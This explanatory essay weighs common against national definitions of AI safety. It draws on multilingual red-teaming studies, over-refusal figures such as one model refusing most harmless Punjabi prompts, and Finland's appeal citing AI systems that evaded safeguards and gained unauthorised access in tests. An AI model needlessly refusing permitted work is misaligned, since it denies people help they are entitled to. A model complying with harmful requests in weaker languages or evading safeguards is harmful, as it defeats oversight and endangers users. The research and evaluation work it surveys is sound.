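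Nearly 70% of the biased answers participants found were in regional languages, and 86.1% took only a single prompt, according to Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*. The single-prompt figure is more useful because it means ordinary users could run into such answers without trying. The 70% figure is a share of the problems found, not a failure rate, so a model equally biased in every language would produce the same result if participants sent 70% of their prompts in regional languages.

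All four models are now old. In the next challenge, over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested AI applications for data leaks instead of repeating the measurement, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a benchmark built for Singapore alone. It covers English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, so even a city-state may need tests in five languages.

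India's safety institute has been short of local benchmarks, but two researchers at the American company Oracle have published one. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) uses 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health rumours (for example, that garlic can cure cancer). People who knew the region wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, to test whether models refuse too much. The researchers collected 60,000 answers from ten models and used GPT-4o to label each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

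In the study's headline result, a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. The inconsistency is smaller than this figure suggests, because one different label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If a model gave its usual kind of answer 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others, all 12 labels would match only about 12% of the time.

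The differences between models are easier to interpret. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 3%, while GPT-4o Mini did so 21% of the time and the small, older Qwen 1.5 about 50%. Some models also refused far too many harmless prompts. Mistral 7B, another small model, turned down 61.6% of those in Punjabi, so anyone who chose it because it rarely helped with dangerous requests in that language would also leave most harmless ones unanswered.

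One prompt asked whether Brahmins, traditionally the highest caste, are superior to other castes. GPT-4o, which was supposed to label the answers rather than the questions, chose "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri treat this as a sign of weaker safeguards in the last three languages, but the labels suggest the worse answers were in English and Hindi. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-4o's agreement with the human checkers was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

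Other research supports the narrower claim that models absorb caste prejudice. DECASTE, a 2025 study by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues that Aggarwal and colleagues cite, found that language models reproduced caste stereotypes about social life, work, education and politics. A test that never mentions caste would not detect these stereotypes, however many languages it covered.

### How an average can hide a language

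Developers often combine their results for all languages into one score. Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator lets an AI system fail at most 3% of test prompts, and that a company submits these results:

| Language | Prompts | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Swahili | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.1% | 210 |

The system passes, although it fails in Swahili at four times the permitted rate. In fact, it could fail 21% of the Swahili prompts and still pass, because the limit allows 300 failures and English uses up only 90. If the company had tested 5,000 prompts in each language, the overall rate would have been 6.5% and the same system would have failed. (These are rates on prompts that testers designed to cause trouble, so a Swahili speaker would not get a harmful answer in 12% of ordinary conversations.)

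A separate score for each language solves this, as long as each language has enough prompts. A measured rate of 12% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way with 1,000 Swahili prompts, but more than six with 100.

Safety evaluations often combine results from several languages into one score. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1, then its newest frontier model, on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The company combined the results for all seven languages. The model avoided helping with the harm 94.67% of the time on its own and 99.53% of the time with the standing instructions it gets in Anthropic's chat app.

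The published average could hide differences between the seven languages, though their scores may well have been nearly equal. If each language had the same number of prompts and all the failures were in one, the failure rate there would have been about 37% for the model on its own and 3% in the app, but such an extreme result is unlikely. The test included no language native to sub-Saharan Africa, such as Swahili or Hausa, so the average gives no information about them.

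Even a test that lists a language may cover it badly. The audit *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examines about 20 collections of safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French. Claims of wide coverage routinely did not hold when the auditors looked at one language at a time, and the problems were mostly worse in languages with less digital text. A buyer in northern Nigeria who reads that a model has passed a test "including Hausa" should ask how many Hausa prompts there were and who checked them.

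### Are the gaps real, and are they closing?

In 2023, GPT-4 complied with harmful requests 79% of the time in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training, and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Newer models show a more mixed pattern.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.9 million answers in ten languages from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. It covers 61 configurations, counting the same model at different settings separately. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including all 16 of Grok's. Grok failed on 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3%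 in Bengali, so an official in Dhaka cannot assume that every model is less safe in Bengali than in English.

Grok-3 gave the fewest unsafe answers in the Indian benchmark, but the Grok family had the highest failure rate in the study by Zhang and colleagues. They tested newer Grok models and deliberately tried to get harmful help from them, whereas many of the Indian prompts were ordinary questions about sensitive subjects. A ministry that used only one of these rankings to choose its models could choose badly.

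Models still had weak spots in the low-resource languages. After allowing for how hard each language was in general, Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of prompts were harder for models to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The figure was 34% for Swahili and between 17% and 27% for the other seven languages. The biggest gaps tended to involve theft and weapons rather than discrimination, so the problem was not confined to culturally sensitive topics.

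Poor translation explains only a few of these results. Native speakers checked 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable faults in 11%. In one, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, so answering it was harmless. But translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the gaps between languages. Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers looked at 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

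Another possibility is that the models don't understand the language well enough. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests in low-resource languages often confuse unsafe behaviour with basic grammatical failure, and it has models choose between set answers to avoid the problem. Confusion can also make a model look safe. In the joint test of 2025, one French answer passed only because the model had misunderstood the request. But Zhang and colleagues checked whether incomprehension explained Grok's good results outside English. They found it in just 2.2% of cases, and correcting for it changed the failure rate by less than one point.

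Users may not care about this distinction, but it matters to whoever has to fix the model, because training it to refuse dangerous requests will not help if it can't write Hausa.

The best models have probably narrowed the gap since 2023, although the tests used different prompts and their results don't form a single trend. The small offline models in the Hausa study lagged far behind the frontier model, so improvements in frontier models will probably reach some of the most exposed users late.

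Developers also add separate filters that screen messages for harm, and these too perform unevenly across languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of filters scored highest in English. The best scored 98.56 out of 100 in English on a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. *UbuntuGuard* calls this score "a deceptive ceiling" because it did not carry over to low-resource languages.

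### When the same answer does different harm

A model that behaves the same way everywhere can still pose different risks because local conditions differ. One of the Cantonese prompts in the joint test concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute graded the answers under Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in January 2016. In Britain the poem stays in copyright until the end of 2035. The same answer could therefore be harmless in Canada but help someone break the law in Britain.

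A more serious example comes from India, where many people use initials to hide their caste, which a full surname can reveal, as Aggarwal and colleagues note. A program that completed people's names from public records would be a minor convenience in some countries, but in India it could expose someone to discrimination, even if every name was correct. A privacy test that checked only for leaked addresses and identity numbers would miss this risk.

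The risk also depends on how much people rely on the system. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that Western frameworks focus on self-driving cars, while the pressing risk in India is that AI will direct welfare payments to the wrong people. Suppose the same program rejected 2% of valid claims in two countries. A family with savings and a lawyer could wait for an appeal, but one that lives on the payment and cannot read the rejection letter might go hungry.

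They also count lost benefits as a risk, for example when a farming tool helps large farms but not smallholders with poor internet connections. This is a very broad idea of safety, since almost any public service that reaches some people and not others would then be unsafe. The farming example does pass their "new version" test, because a version that worked offline would help the smallholders.

The evidence for this kind of difference is much thinner than the evidence about languages. Aggarwal and colleagues concede that India has too few documented cases of harm from AI to support a proper risk classification. None of the tests described here compared how many people the same model harmed in two countries. Poverty and weak institutions very plausibly make the same error more harmful, but nobody can yet say by how much.

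### Risks that do not depend on the country

Some dangers are much the same everywhere. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, November 2026), governments call the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global". The declaration doesn't measure those risks, but its reasoning is sound for some harms. For example, a pathogen made with a model's help could spread across borders, whatever language its maker had used with the model.

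The risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks depends only partly on the country. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, produced working attacks on software flaws in 245 of 250 trials. A flaw in a widely used program is the same in Nairobi as in London, but a hospital that installs updates late stays vulnerable for longer.

Tests for these shared dangers still need to cover many languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on weapons and hacking, reports that models' safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in languages with little training data. If a model refused a request in English for help making a pathogen but agreed to the same request in Telugu, it would also endanger millions of people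 who speak neither language.

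## What is the case for tailoring the definition to each country?

Tailoring AI safety to a country can mean three things. Kenya, for example, could adopt a definition that counts harms other countries leave out. It could use the same definition as other countries but set different priorities, such as putting mobile-money fraud ahead of biological weapons. Or it could change only the tests, as Okolo does in recommending that models be judged on Thailand's medical licensing exam as well as the American bar exam. The uneven results across languages are reason enough for local tests. Advocates of tailoring make five main arguments, and not all of them justify a separate definition.

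### Exposure and the capacity to respond

The argument for tailoring is that governments should worry about different things because the same AI system can do more harm where people rely on it more or cope less well when it goes wrong. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) make this case for Africa in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They accept that AI may be less widespread in Africa than elsewhere, but think the risks are just as urgent and potentially more severe. In Ghana, for example, scammers use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives and ask for mobile-money transfers. Ghana and Kenya have also built industries on call centres and other outsourced office work, which chatbots can increasingly do.

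Suppose criminals with a voice-cloning tool call a million people in each of two countries, and one person in a hundred sends them $50. Victims in each country lose $500,000. If banks in the first country recover 80% of the money and mobile-money firms in the second recover 10%, the final losses are $100,000 in the first and $450,000 in the second. The tool and the number of victims are the same, but the second country has much more reason to put cloned voices at the top of its list of AI risks.

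African governments' capacity to respond appears limited. Segun and colleagues cite an index that found evidence of any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 11 of 41 African countries, though its data are old, covering November 2021 to November 2023. In September 2025 the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, where several of the white paper's authors work, launched an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). Whitehead (2026) reports in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* that Rwanda approved the agency in June 2026.

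Segun and colleagues propose a five-point plan:

- base AI policy on the human rights of the people most vulnerable to its social and economic harms;
- set up an African AI safety institute to test local models and, with enough computing power, frontier ones;
- teach the public about AI and its risks;
- build an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages;
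- hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

Only the first point has much to do with which harms count. The others concern institutions, education, tests and diplomacy, and a government could carry them out under almost any definition of AI safety. Segun and colleagues even sort Africa's risks under the headings of the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put both lost call-centre jobs and the electronic waste that ends up in Accra under systemic risks. If the international list already covers these problems, African countries may need to rank the risks for themselves, but they probably don't need a separate list.

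A defender of separate definitions could reply that a ranking soon becomes a definition in practice, because a small institute will test only for the first few risks on its list. That is probably true, but the rest of the list is still useful. The government can use it to look for other countries' results on risks it can't afford to study, and citizens can use it to point out what their institute has neglected.

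The argument from exposure therefore supports different priorities. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) take a similar view in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. They expect some harms to be worse in Africa but stress that the risks are universal. They propose a regional task force because they doubt that countries could respond quickly enough alone.

### Harms that depend on local law and history

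Some harms exist only because of a country's laws or history. The clearest examples come from India, such as a program that reveals someone's caste by completing their surname, or one that tells parents the sex of a foetus. Both can cause harm even when the AI's output is accurate. Someone in London drawing up a list of AI failures would have little reason to think of either.

The obvious objection to tailoring is that countries could share broad headings and each add its own examples under them. Caste prejudice is a form of discrimination, and exposing someone's surname is a breach of privacy. This approach works well for caste, since researchers wrote test prompts about it for South Asian languages without needing a new definition of safety.

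It works less well for the prenatal scan, where the parents want the answer, nobody's data has leaked and the harm comes from India's history of sex selection. A shared definition could include a heading for "uses that break local law", but China's ban on certain political content would then become part of everyone's definition. Governments that objected would have to agree on which national laws count, which is the disagreement the shared definition was supposed to settle. So this argument supports different definitions, at least for some harms.

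It is hard to say how many harms are like this, because writers who appeal to history and culture often give examples of something else. *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies* (Ramlal, 2025) describes how slavery and indentured labour broke up the languages of the people brought to the Caribbean. The Creole languages spoken there now often have no standard spelling and few large digital collections of text, so AI systems may misinterpret what people write. This is a serious problem, but a system that misinterprets its users is malfunctioning by anyone's definition, and the remedy is better data and tests.

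Ramlal also wants AI safety to include job losses and efforts to reverse the "brain drain" of skilled workers. This would change the definition, but not for reasons specific to the Caribbean. The brain drain also fits poorly, since engineers leave for better pay and better laboratories whether or not any AI system has harmed anyone, and a government can treat emigration as urgent without calling it AI safety.

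A better candidate comes from the African Observatory on Responsible AI's submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Following the African Union's strategy, the submission lists "risks to African values" as a separate category. These include the risk that frontier models will displace indigenous knowledge because they contain too little of Africa's languages and cultures. A model could give farmers sound advice and still contribute to this loss if the farmers then stopped teaching their children what they knew. However, the submission doesn't explain how a tester would measure the loss, and until someone does, it will be difficult to hold a developer responsible.

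### A say in the rules

A definition of AI safety determines whose injuries count, so writing one is partly a political decision. If people should have a say in political decisions that affect them, they should have a say in this one, but most of the world had little part in writing the definitions now in use. This argument applies even when a foreign definition is good, because its quality does not make up for the lack of consent.

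At Brookings' 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, Māori researcher Ben Kereopa-Yorke said that people from what he called the global majority should write their own definition of AI safety and "don't need to inherit it from anyone else". Maia Levy Daniel told the same audience that Latin America had no clear definition of AI safety, and that Spanish perhaps lacked even a perfect translation of the term.

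But a government may not define AI safety as its people would. Segun and colleagues describe activists in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, who fear that the authorities could use facial-recognition cameras for surveillance. Ugandan police said similar cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists pointed to the government's record on human rights. If either government defined AI safety as the protection of public order, it could count the cameras as a safety measure.

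The early-warning system that Segun and colleagues propose could be misused in the same way. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory stories in languages such as Swahili and Oromo, and help authorities and journalists act on them. Officials who treat opposition as incitement could use it to find their critics.

National legislation does not guarantee public involvement either, since a bill can reach parliament without much influence from citizens. In *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, Levy Daniel (2025) finds that the region's AI bills tend to be vague or to give the executive too much power over when and how the rules apply. Most of them noticeably follow the EU's AI Act, and ChatGPT wrote an entire Costa Rican bill.

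Supporters of self-government can reply that nobody elected the standards committees or the AI companies. That is a fair point against letting those bodies decide alone, but it does not make an unaccountable ministry any better. A more useful reply is that the quality of the process matters. Brazil's Senate bill came out of three years of discussion with the groups concerned, and Levy Daniel considers it far more detailed than most of its neighbours' bills. One bill can't show that consultation produced the extra detail, but it does show that a country can involve people other than ministers in writing its own rules.

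Several advocates of local definitions also want limits on what governments may decide. Segun and colleagues put human rights first in their plan. The African Observatory on Responsible AI criticizes global frameworks for wrongly assuming that all countries face similar problems. But it also asks the UN for enforceable minimum standards and for red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention. Anyone who accepts such limits also accepts that part of the definition should be the same in every country.

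The country may not be the right unit for a definition. Kereopa-Yorke was speaking about the indigenous peoples of Oceania, some of whom live in Australia and New Zealand, where they are minorities. A national definition could overlook them as easily as an international one. People can also have a say without separate definitions. At the webinar, Ramlal preferred one broad global definition, from which each region would take what fits its circumstances.

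People who are free to define AI safety for themselves might not do so in the way outsiders expect. When the moderator asked the speakers for their definitions, Grace Chege, of an African research programme called ILINA, centred hers on frontier systems, while Ramlal's included social wellbeing and fundamental rights. The argument from self-government supports a country's right to adopt a different definition, but it doesn't show that the country should adopt one or what that definition should contain.

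### A definition that existing institutions can apply

Safety rules protect people only if a country can apply them. Jam Kraprayoon, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the Brookings webinar that people write safety frameworks with their own country's institutions in mind. A country that copies whole sections of the EU's AI Act may lack the means to enforce them. A law can also fail to give officials anything to enforce. Peru passed Latin America's first AI law in 2023, but Levy Daniel reports that civil society groups criticised it for declaring aims without concrete measures to achieve them.

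Weak capacity could equally be a reason to adopt a ready-made standard. A country with ten AI specialists can hardly spare them for two years to draft definitions. A standard from abroad already defines its terms, and there may already be tests, training materials and companies that know how to use it.

The best recent evidence on capacity comes from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group from Chinese institutions. It assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI, using public documents up to the end of August 2026. It graded each country on 22 indicators, from S (the best) through A, B and C to D, based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the country had an official channel for reporting AI incidents. A grade of S or A meant that the country had "relatively stable arrangements".

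| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries with an S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling risks when systems are deployed | About a fifth |

Countries seem to find it easier to write rules than to test systems or act on the results. This weakens the case for a ready-made standard, which mainly saves a country the work of writing its own. The assessment counts an exact copy of an international standard as a national one, and it credits France, Germany and Italy with the EU's laws. A country can therefore improve its grades for having rules by borrowing them. Evidence that it has put the rules into practice has to come from records of inspections, penalties or exercises.

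A country that lacks testers would still lack them if it wrote its own definition. The World Internet Conference did not compare countries that borrowed their rules with countries that wrote their own, so its results can't show which approach works better.

They also reveal little about poor countries. The sample has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and only three poorer ones: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. These three had about the same overall readiness as the upper-middle-income group, and both groups were well behind the rich countries. But three countries are too few to represent all the others at their income level. A government that publishes little may also look less prepared than it is. For these reasons, the World Internet Conference warns against treating the assessment as a ranking.

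The assessment also excludes general data-protection and cybersecurity laws unless they mention AI. Yet these may be the most useful tools a poor country has. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data-protection laws and 39 with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws. A data-protection regulator that knows nothing about adversarial testing may still be able to stop a lending app from harvesting its customers' contacts. The best argument for fitting AI safety to existing institutions is that a government can start with officials who already have legal powers.

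Taken too far, however, this approach would lead governments to leave whatever they can't test out of their definitions. Segun and colleagues report that African groups lack the computing power to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models. If African governments excluded cyberattacks and biological weapons from AI safety for that reason, their citizens would be in just as much danger. It would be better to keep these harms in the definition and share the work of testing for them.

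Kraprayoon said that many South-East Asian countries were considering a regional AI safety network with a shared secretariat, because they could not staff institutes of their own. *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) reviews 11 countries in the region and similarly recommends local rules that governments harmonise through ASEAN, the regional bloc. In Africa, Eswatini's new standards centre aims to make the continent's businesses less reliant on outside assessments, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Both approaches change who does the testing and how, but neither requires a different list of harms.

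### Safety as a help to development

Many ministers worry that safety rules will slow growth. Around the time of the 2025 Paris summit, Kraprayoon found that the South-East Asian policymakers he spoke to worried most about missing out on AI. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that safety helps development because failures seriously harm poor countries, people adopt technologies they trust, and investors like clear and stable rules. They add that safety measures work best when they address local risks.

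Their evidence on costs is mixed. They say a ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies in 2022 cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP. That is a good reason to invest in cybersecurity, with or without AI. They also put the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at "10% of their gross domestic product (GDP), or $4.12 billion". The percentage and the dollar amount can't both be right, because Africa's combined GDP was well over $2 trillion, and $4.12 billion is less than 1% of that.

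Wiaterek and colleagues cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced power, as an example of what happens when planners ignore local risks such as limited engineering capacity. But politics also played a large part. The Philippine government shelved the plant in 1986, shortly after the Chernobyl disaster and the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, whose government had built it. Wiaterek and colleagues contrast Bataan with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which builds safety standards into its help for countries that want nuclear technology. The agency's standards are international, however, so the comparison supports common standards that each country applies with its own conditions in mind.

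Wiaterek and colleagues' other example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service. They credit its success to institutional backing and robust security, which reassured users. Security probably did help, but M-PESA also gave millions of people without bank accounts a convenient way to send money. They do not compare it with a secure service that failed or an insecure one that spread. An opponent of early regulation could use the same example, because Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007, four years before parliament passed a general law on payment systems. But the operator had to keep customers' money in trust from the start. The case fits a modest version of the argument, in which a few well-chosen safeguards come first and detailed rules follow.

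The argument about trust also has a problem. Wiaterek and colleagues say that the public in these countries already trusts AI a great deal. If so, people have not been waiting for safety frameworks to adopt it. They may instead trust it too much, as when a patient believes a fluent but wrong answer about tuberculosis in Hausa. Safety measures would still be worthwhile because they would prevent harm, and perhaps a later collapse in confidence, but they might not speed up adoption.

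Even if safety does help development, that is a reason to spend money on it and to test for local risks, but not for each country to define it separately. The point about investors favours common rules, since a company that wants to sell the same medical chatbot in ten African countries would rather meet one definition of safety than ten. The African Observatory on Responsible AI emphasises local conditions, but it also wants national rules to be interoperable because it fears that a patchwork of them would hold back African businesses trying to expand across borders.

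## What is lost when each country defines AI safety for itself?

Supporters of a common definition of AI safety argue that separate national definitions would raise costs for companies that sell the same chatbot in ten countries. They also argue that separate definitions let dangers cross borders, make test results hard to compare, give governments a pretext for censorship and draw attention away from the gravest risks. The arguments about cost, comparison and censorship apply to any AI system, including a bank's lending program. The argument about lost attention concerns frontier AI, and the argument about borders is much stronger for frontier AI than for most other systems.

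### Harms that a country cannot keep out

Suppose a country treats AI safety as a matter of bias and privacy, and a laboratory there publishes a model that can help people design a pathogen. The laboratory has broken no safety rule at home. If it releases the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), people anywhere can download the model and remove its safeguards. A neighbouring country that tests its own models for this danger is hardly any safer, because an outbreak could start in either country.

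Cyberattacks cross borders too, but each country can do more about them alone. In November 2026 attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. The government did not name the attackers or an AI model, so the attack is not evidence that another country's definition of AI safety was to blame. Britain's response included a domestic measure, a new bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

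Loss of control is the hardest of these dangers to assess. The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister on 29 November that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Every country with a frontier laboratory therefore has good reason to count loss of control as a safety risk. They have less reason to all adopt the same test, because if nobody yet knows which test works, they could all miss the same flaw.

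Governments can protect their people from many other harms that come from abroad. The small models that gave bad medical advice in Hausa came from foreign developers, but Nigeria could test them and keep them out of its clinics, however the developers' own governments defined safety. Nigeria has no similar way to keep out a pathogen. The argument from cross-border harm is therefore strongest where the victims' own government cannot protect them. Fraud is in between, since a scammer with a cloned voice can call from another country, but banks in the victim's country can delay a suspicious payment.

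Even for frontier AI, the argument supports only a common minimum definition. Kenya could add mobile-money fraud to its own definition without endangering anyone else. The danger comes from what countries leave out, and at present mainly from what is left out by the few countries where companies build frontier models. If Malawi's definition omitted biological weapons, people elsewhere would be at little extra risk. That could change if developers moved to countries with weak rules, or if building a dangerous model became cheap enough to do almost anywhere.

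### The call by 22 leaders

In September 2026 Finland and Norway asked other governments to support common rules for frontier AI. Their appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases in which AI systems got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It makes three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
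- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds".

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Norway counted 22 leaders behind the appeal at its launch. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. Most represented rich countries, but the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Moldova signed too. The United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, were not on the list, and neither were Britain and India.

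The appeal calls for common standards, but only for frontier models. It doesn't mention bias or bad medical advice, so its supporters can define safety as they like for everything else. Kenya, for instance, could back common tests for frontier models while working out its own definition. The appeal also leaves the hardest choices for later, including where to set the thresholds and which incidents count as serious. Although it calls for mandatory tests, the appeal itself is not binding.

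### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the UN in September that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, as reported in Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

By 30 November the plan was called the Manchester Compact and had four "guardrails". The first three were that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Engineers and auditors could turn these into tests and procedures. The fourth was that the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. This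 is so broad that China and Britain could both sign it without changing what they do.

The Prime Minister's Office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and make its expertise available to other countries. Britain is seeking international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Seeking agreement first makes sense for risks that Britain can't control alone, but it also means that British negotiators can't point to a working British law as a model.

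Hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, President Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". G20 ministers, in a statement from their September 2026 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, while leaving room for international discussions. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news report based on Politico's coverage, also lists China's ambitions, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as obstacles. A short list of shared principles looks achievable, but a single set of standards by the end of 2027 looks unlikely.

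### Warnings that nobody adds up

Both plans rely on countries sharing reports of incidents, which is difficult if they don't agree on what an incident is. For example, an AI travel agent might have a fault that makes it send a customer's passport to a stranger once in every 100,000 bookings. If ten countries each make 200,000 bookings, each will have about two cases, which look like bad luck until the countries combine their reports and someone sees enough cases to investigate.

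Now suppose that three countries file their cases under privacy, three file them under cybersecurity, two treat them as consumer complaints, and the last two record nothing because nobody lost money. An analyst who searches one category will find at most six of the 20 cases, and so will miss the pattern even though the fault is the same everywhere. This can happen with a simple booking program as easily as with a frontier model, though a delay in finding the pattern would matter more if the fault could cause a catastrophe.

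Countries can pool safety data without agreeing on what counts as safe, as they already do in medicine. The World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme began in 1968, after the thalidomide disaster, and member countries send it reports of suspected side effects. They need a shared form and shared terms for symptoms to pool these reports, but each country still decides for itself which drugs are safe enough to sell. AI incident registers could likewise record what a system did, to whom and in which language, and each country could then apply its own definition. But officials would have to record some events that their own government doesn't regard as safety problems, and a small ministry may not have the staff to do so.

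Results can also be comparable across countries and still all be wrong in the same way, as they would be if every country tested the small medical models only in English.

### What extra requirements cost

The best-known cost estimate for AI rules comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000–7,500. Together these come to €9,000–14,500, or roughly 5–9% of the system's value. If ten countries each imposed requirements that cost this much, and a supplier could reuse none of its work, the total would be €90,000–145,000, more than half the system's value. If the supplier could reuse everything, it would pay only once. The Commission made its estimate before any company had complied with the law, so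 these totals are only a rough guide.

Evidence from other products supports the general point. *The Cost of Compliance with Product Standards for Firms in Developing Countries* (Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson, 2005) uses a World Bank survey of firms in 16 developing countries. Meeting foreign standards cost these firms about $425,000 each in one-off expenses, or 4.7% of the value they added in production. The firms mostly exported physical goods and may have had to buy new equipment, so a software company's costs could be quite different.

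Some suppliers leave a market instead of paying to comply with its rules. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store around the time the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of these departures may have been a success for the law, if the apps had been misusing people's data. The law was also the same throughout the EU, so the study measures the effect of one demanding rule, not of rules that differ between countries.

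AI companies have skipped markets too. In 2024 Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to companies and individuals based in the EU, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. If a company will withhold a product from a market of about 450 million people, a country of five million has little bargaining power. A legal review costs much the same in both places, but the small country offers far less revenue to cover it.

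An AI supplier may find it easier to ignore a small country's rules than to leave its market. People there can use a foreign chatbot through a website or download a model even if the company has no office or lawyer in the country. They may then have the product without the local tests, warnings in their own language or anyone to sue.

But a different definition doesn't always require a different test, and adding a new one isn't always expensive. Grading 1,000 Swahili answers at five minutes each would take one person about 83 hours, or two working weeks. A company that has spent millions of dollars training a model can afford that. Licences, local audits and product changes are likely to cost far more, so a country that wants to protect its people cheaply should probably start with local test questions.

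A common standard also has costs, and they can fall on firms that don't benefit from it. The firms in the World Bank survey had to meet standards that other countries had set. A start-up in Nairobi that sells only to Kenyan farmers gains nothing from a certificate that Germany accepts, but under a demanding global standard it might have to pay for one anyway. The argument from cost for a common standard applies best to products sold across borders, whether or not they use frontier AI.

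### When "safety" is a cover for something else

A government that can define safety as it pleases may use the word for things that have little to do with preventing harm. Critics see China's rules on political content as the clearest case, but democracies face the same temptation. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. An Indian minister said the answer broke the law. On 1 March the IT ministry told platforms to get the government's permission before offering "unreliable" AI models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later.

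Unreliable models do mislead people, so the ministry was addressing a real problem. But a permit system would also have let officials block a chatbot because they disliked its political answers, and outsiders would have struggled to tell whether a refusal was about reliability or politics.

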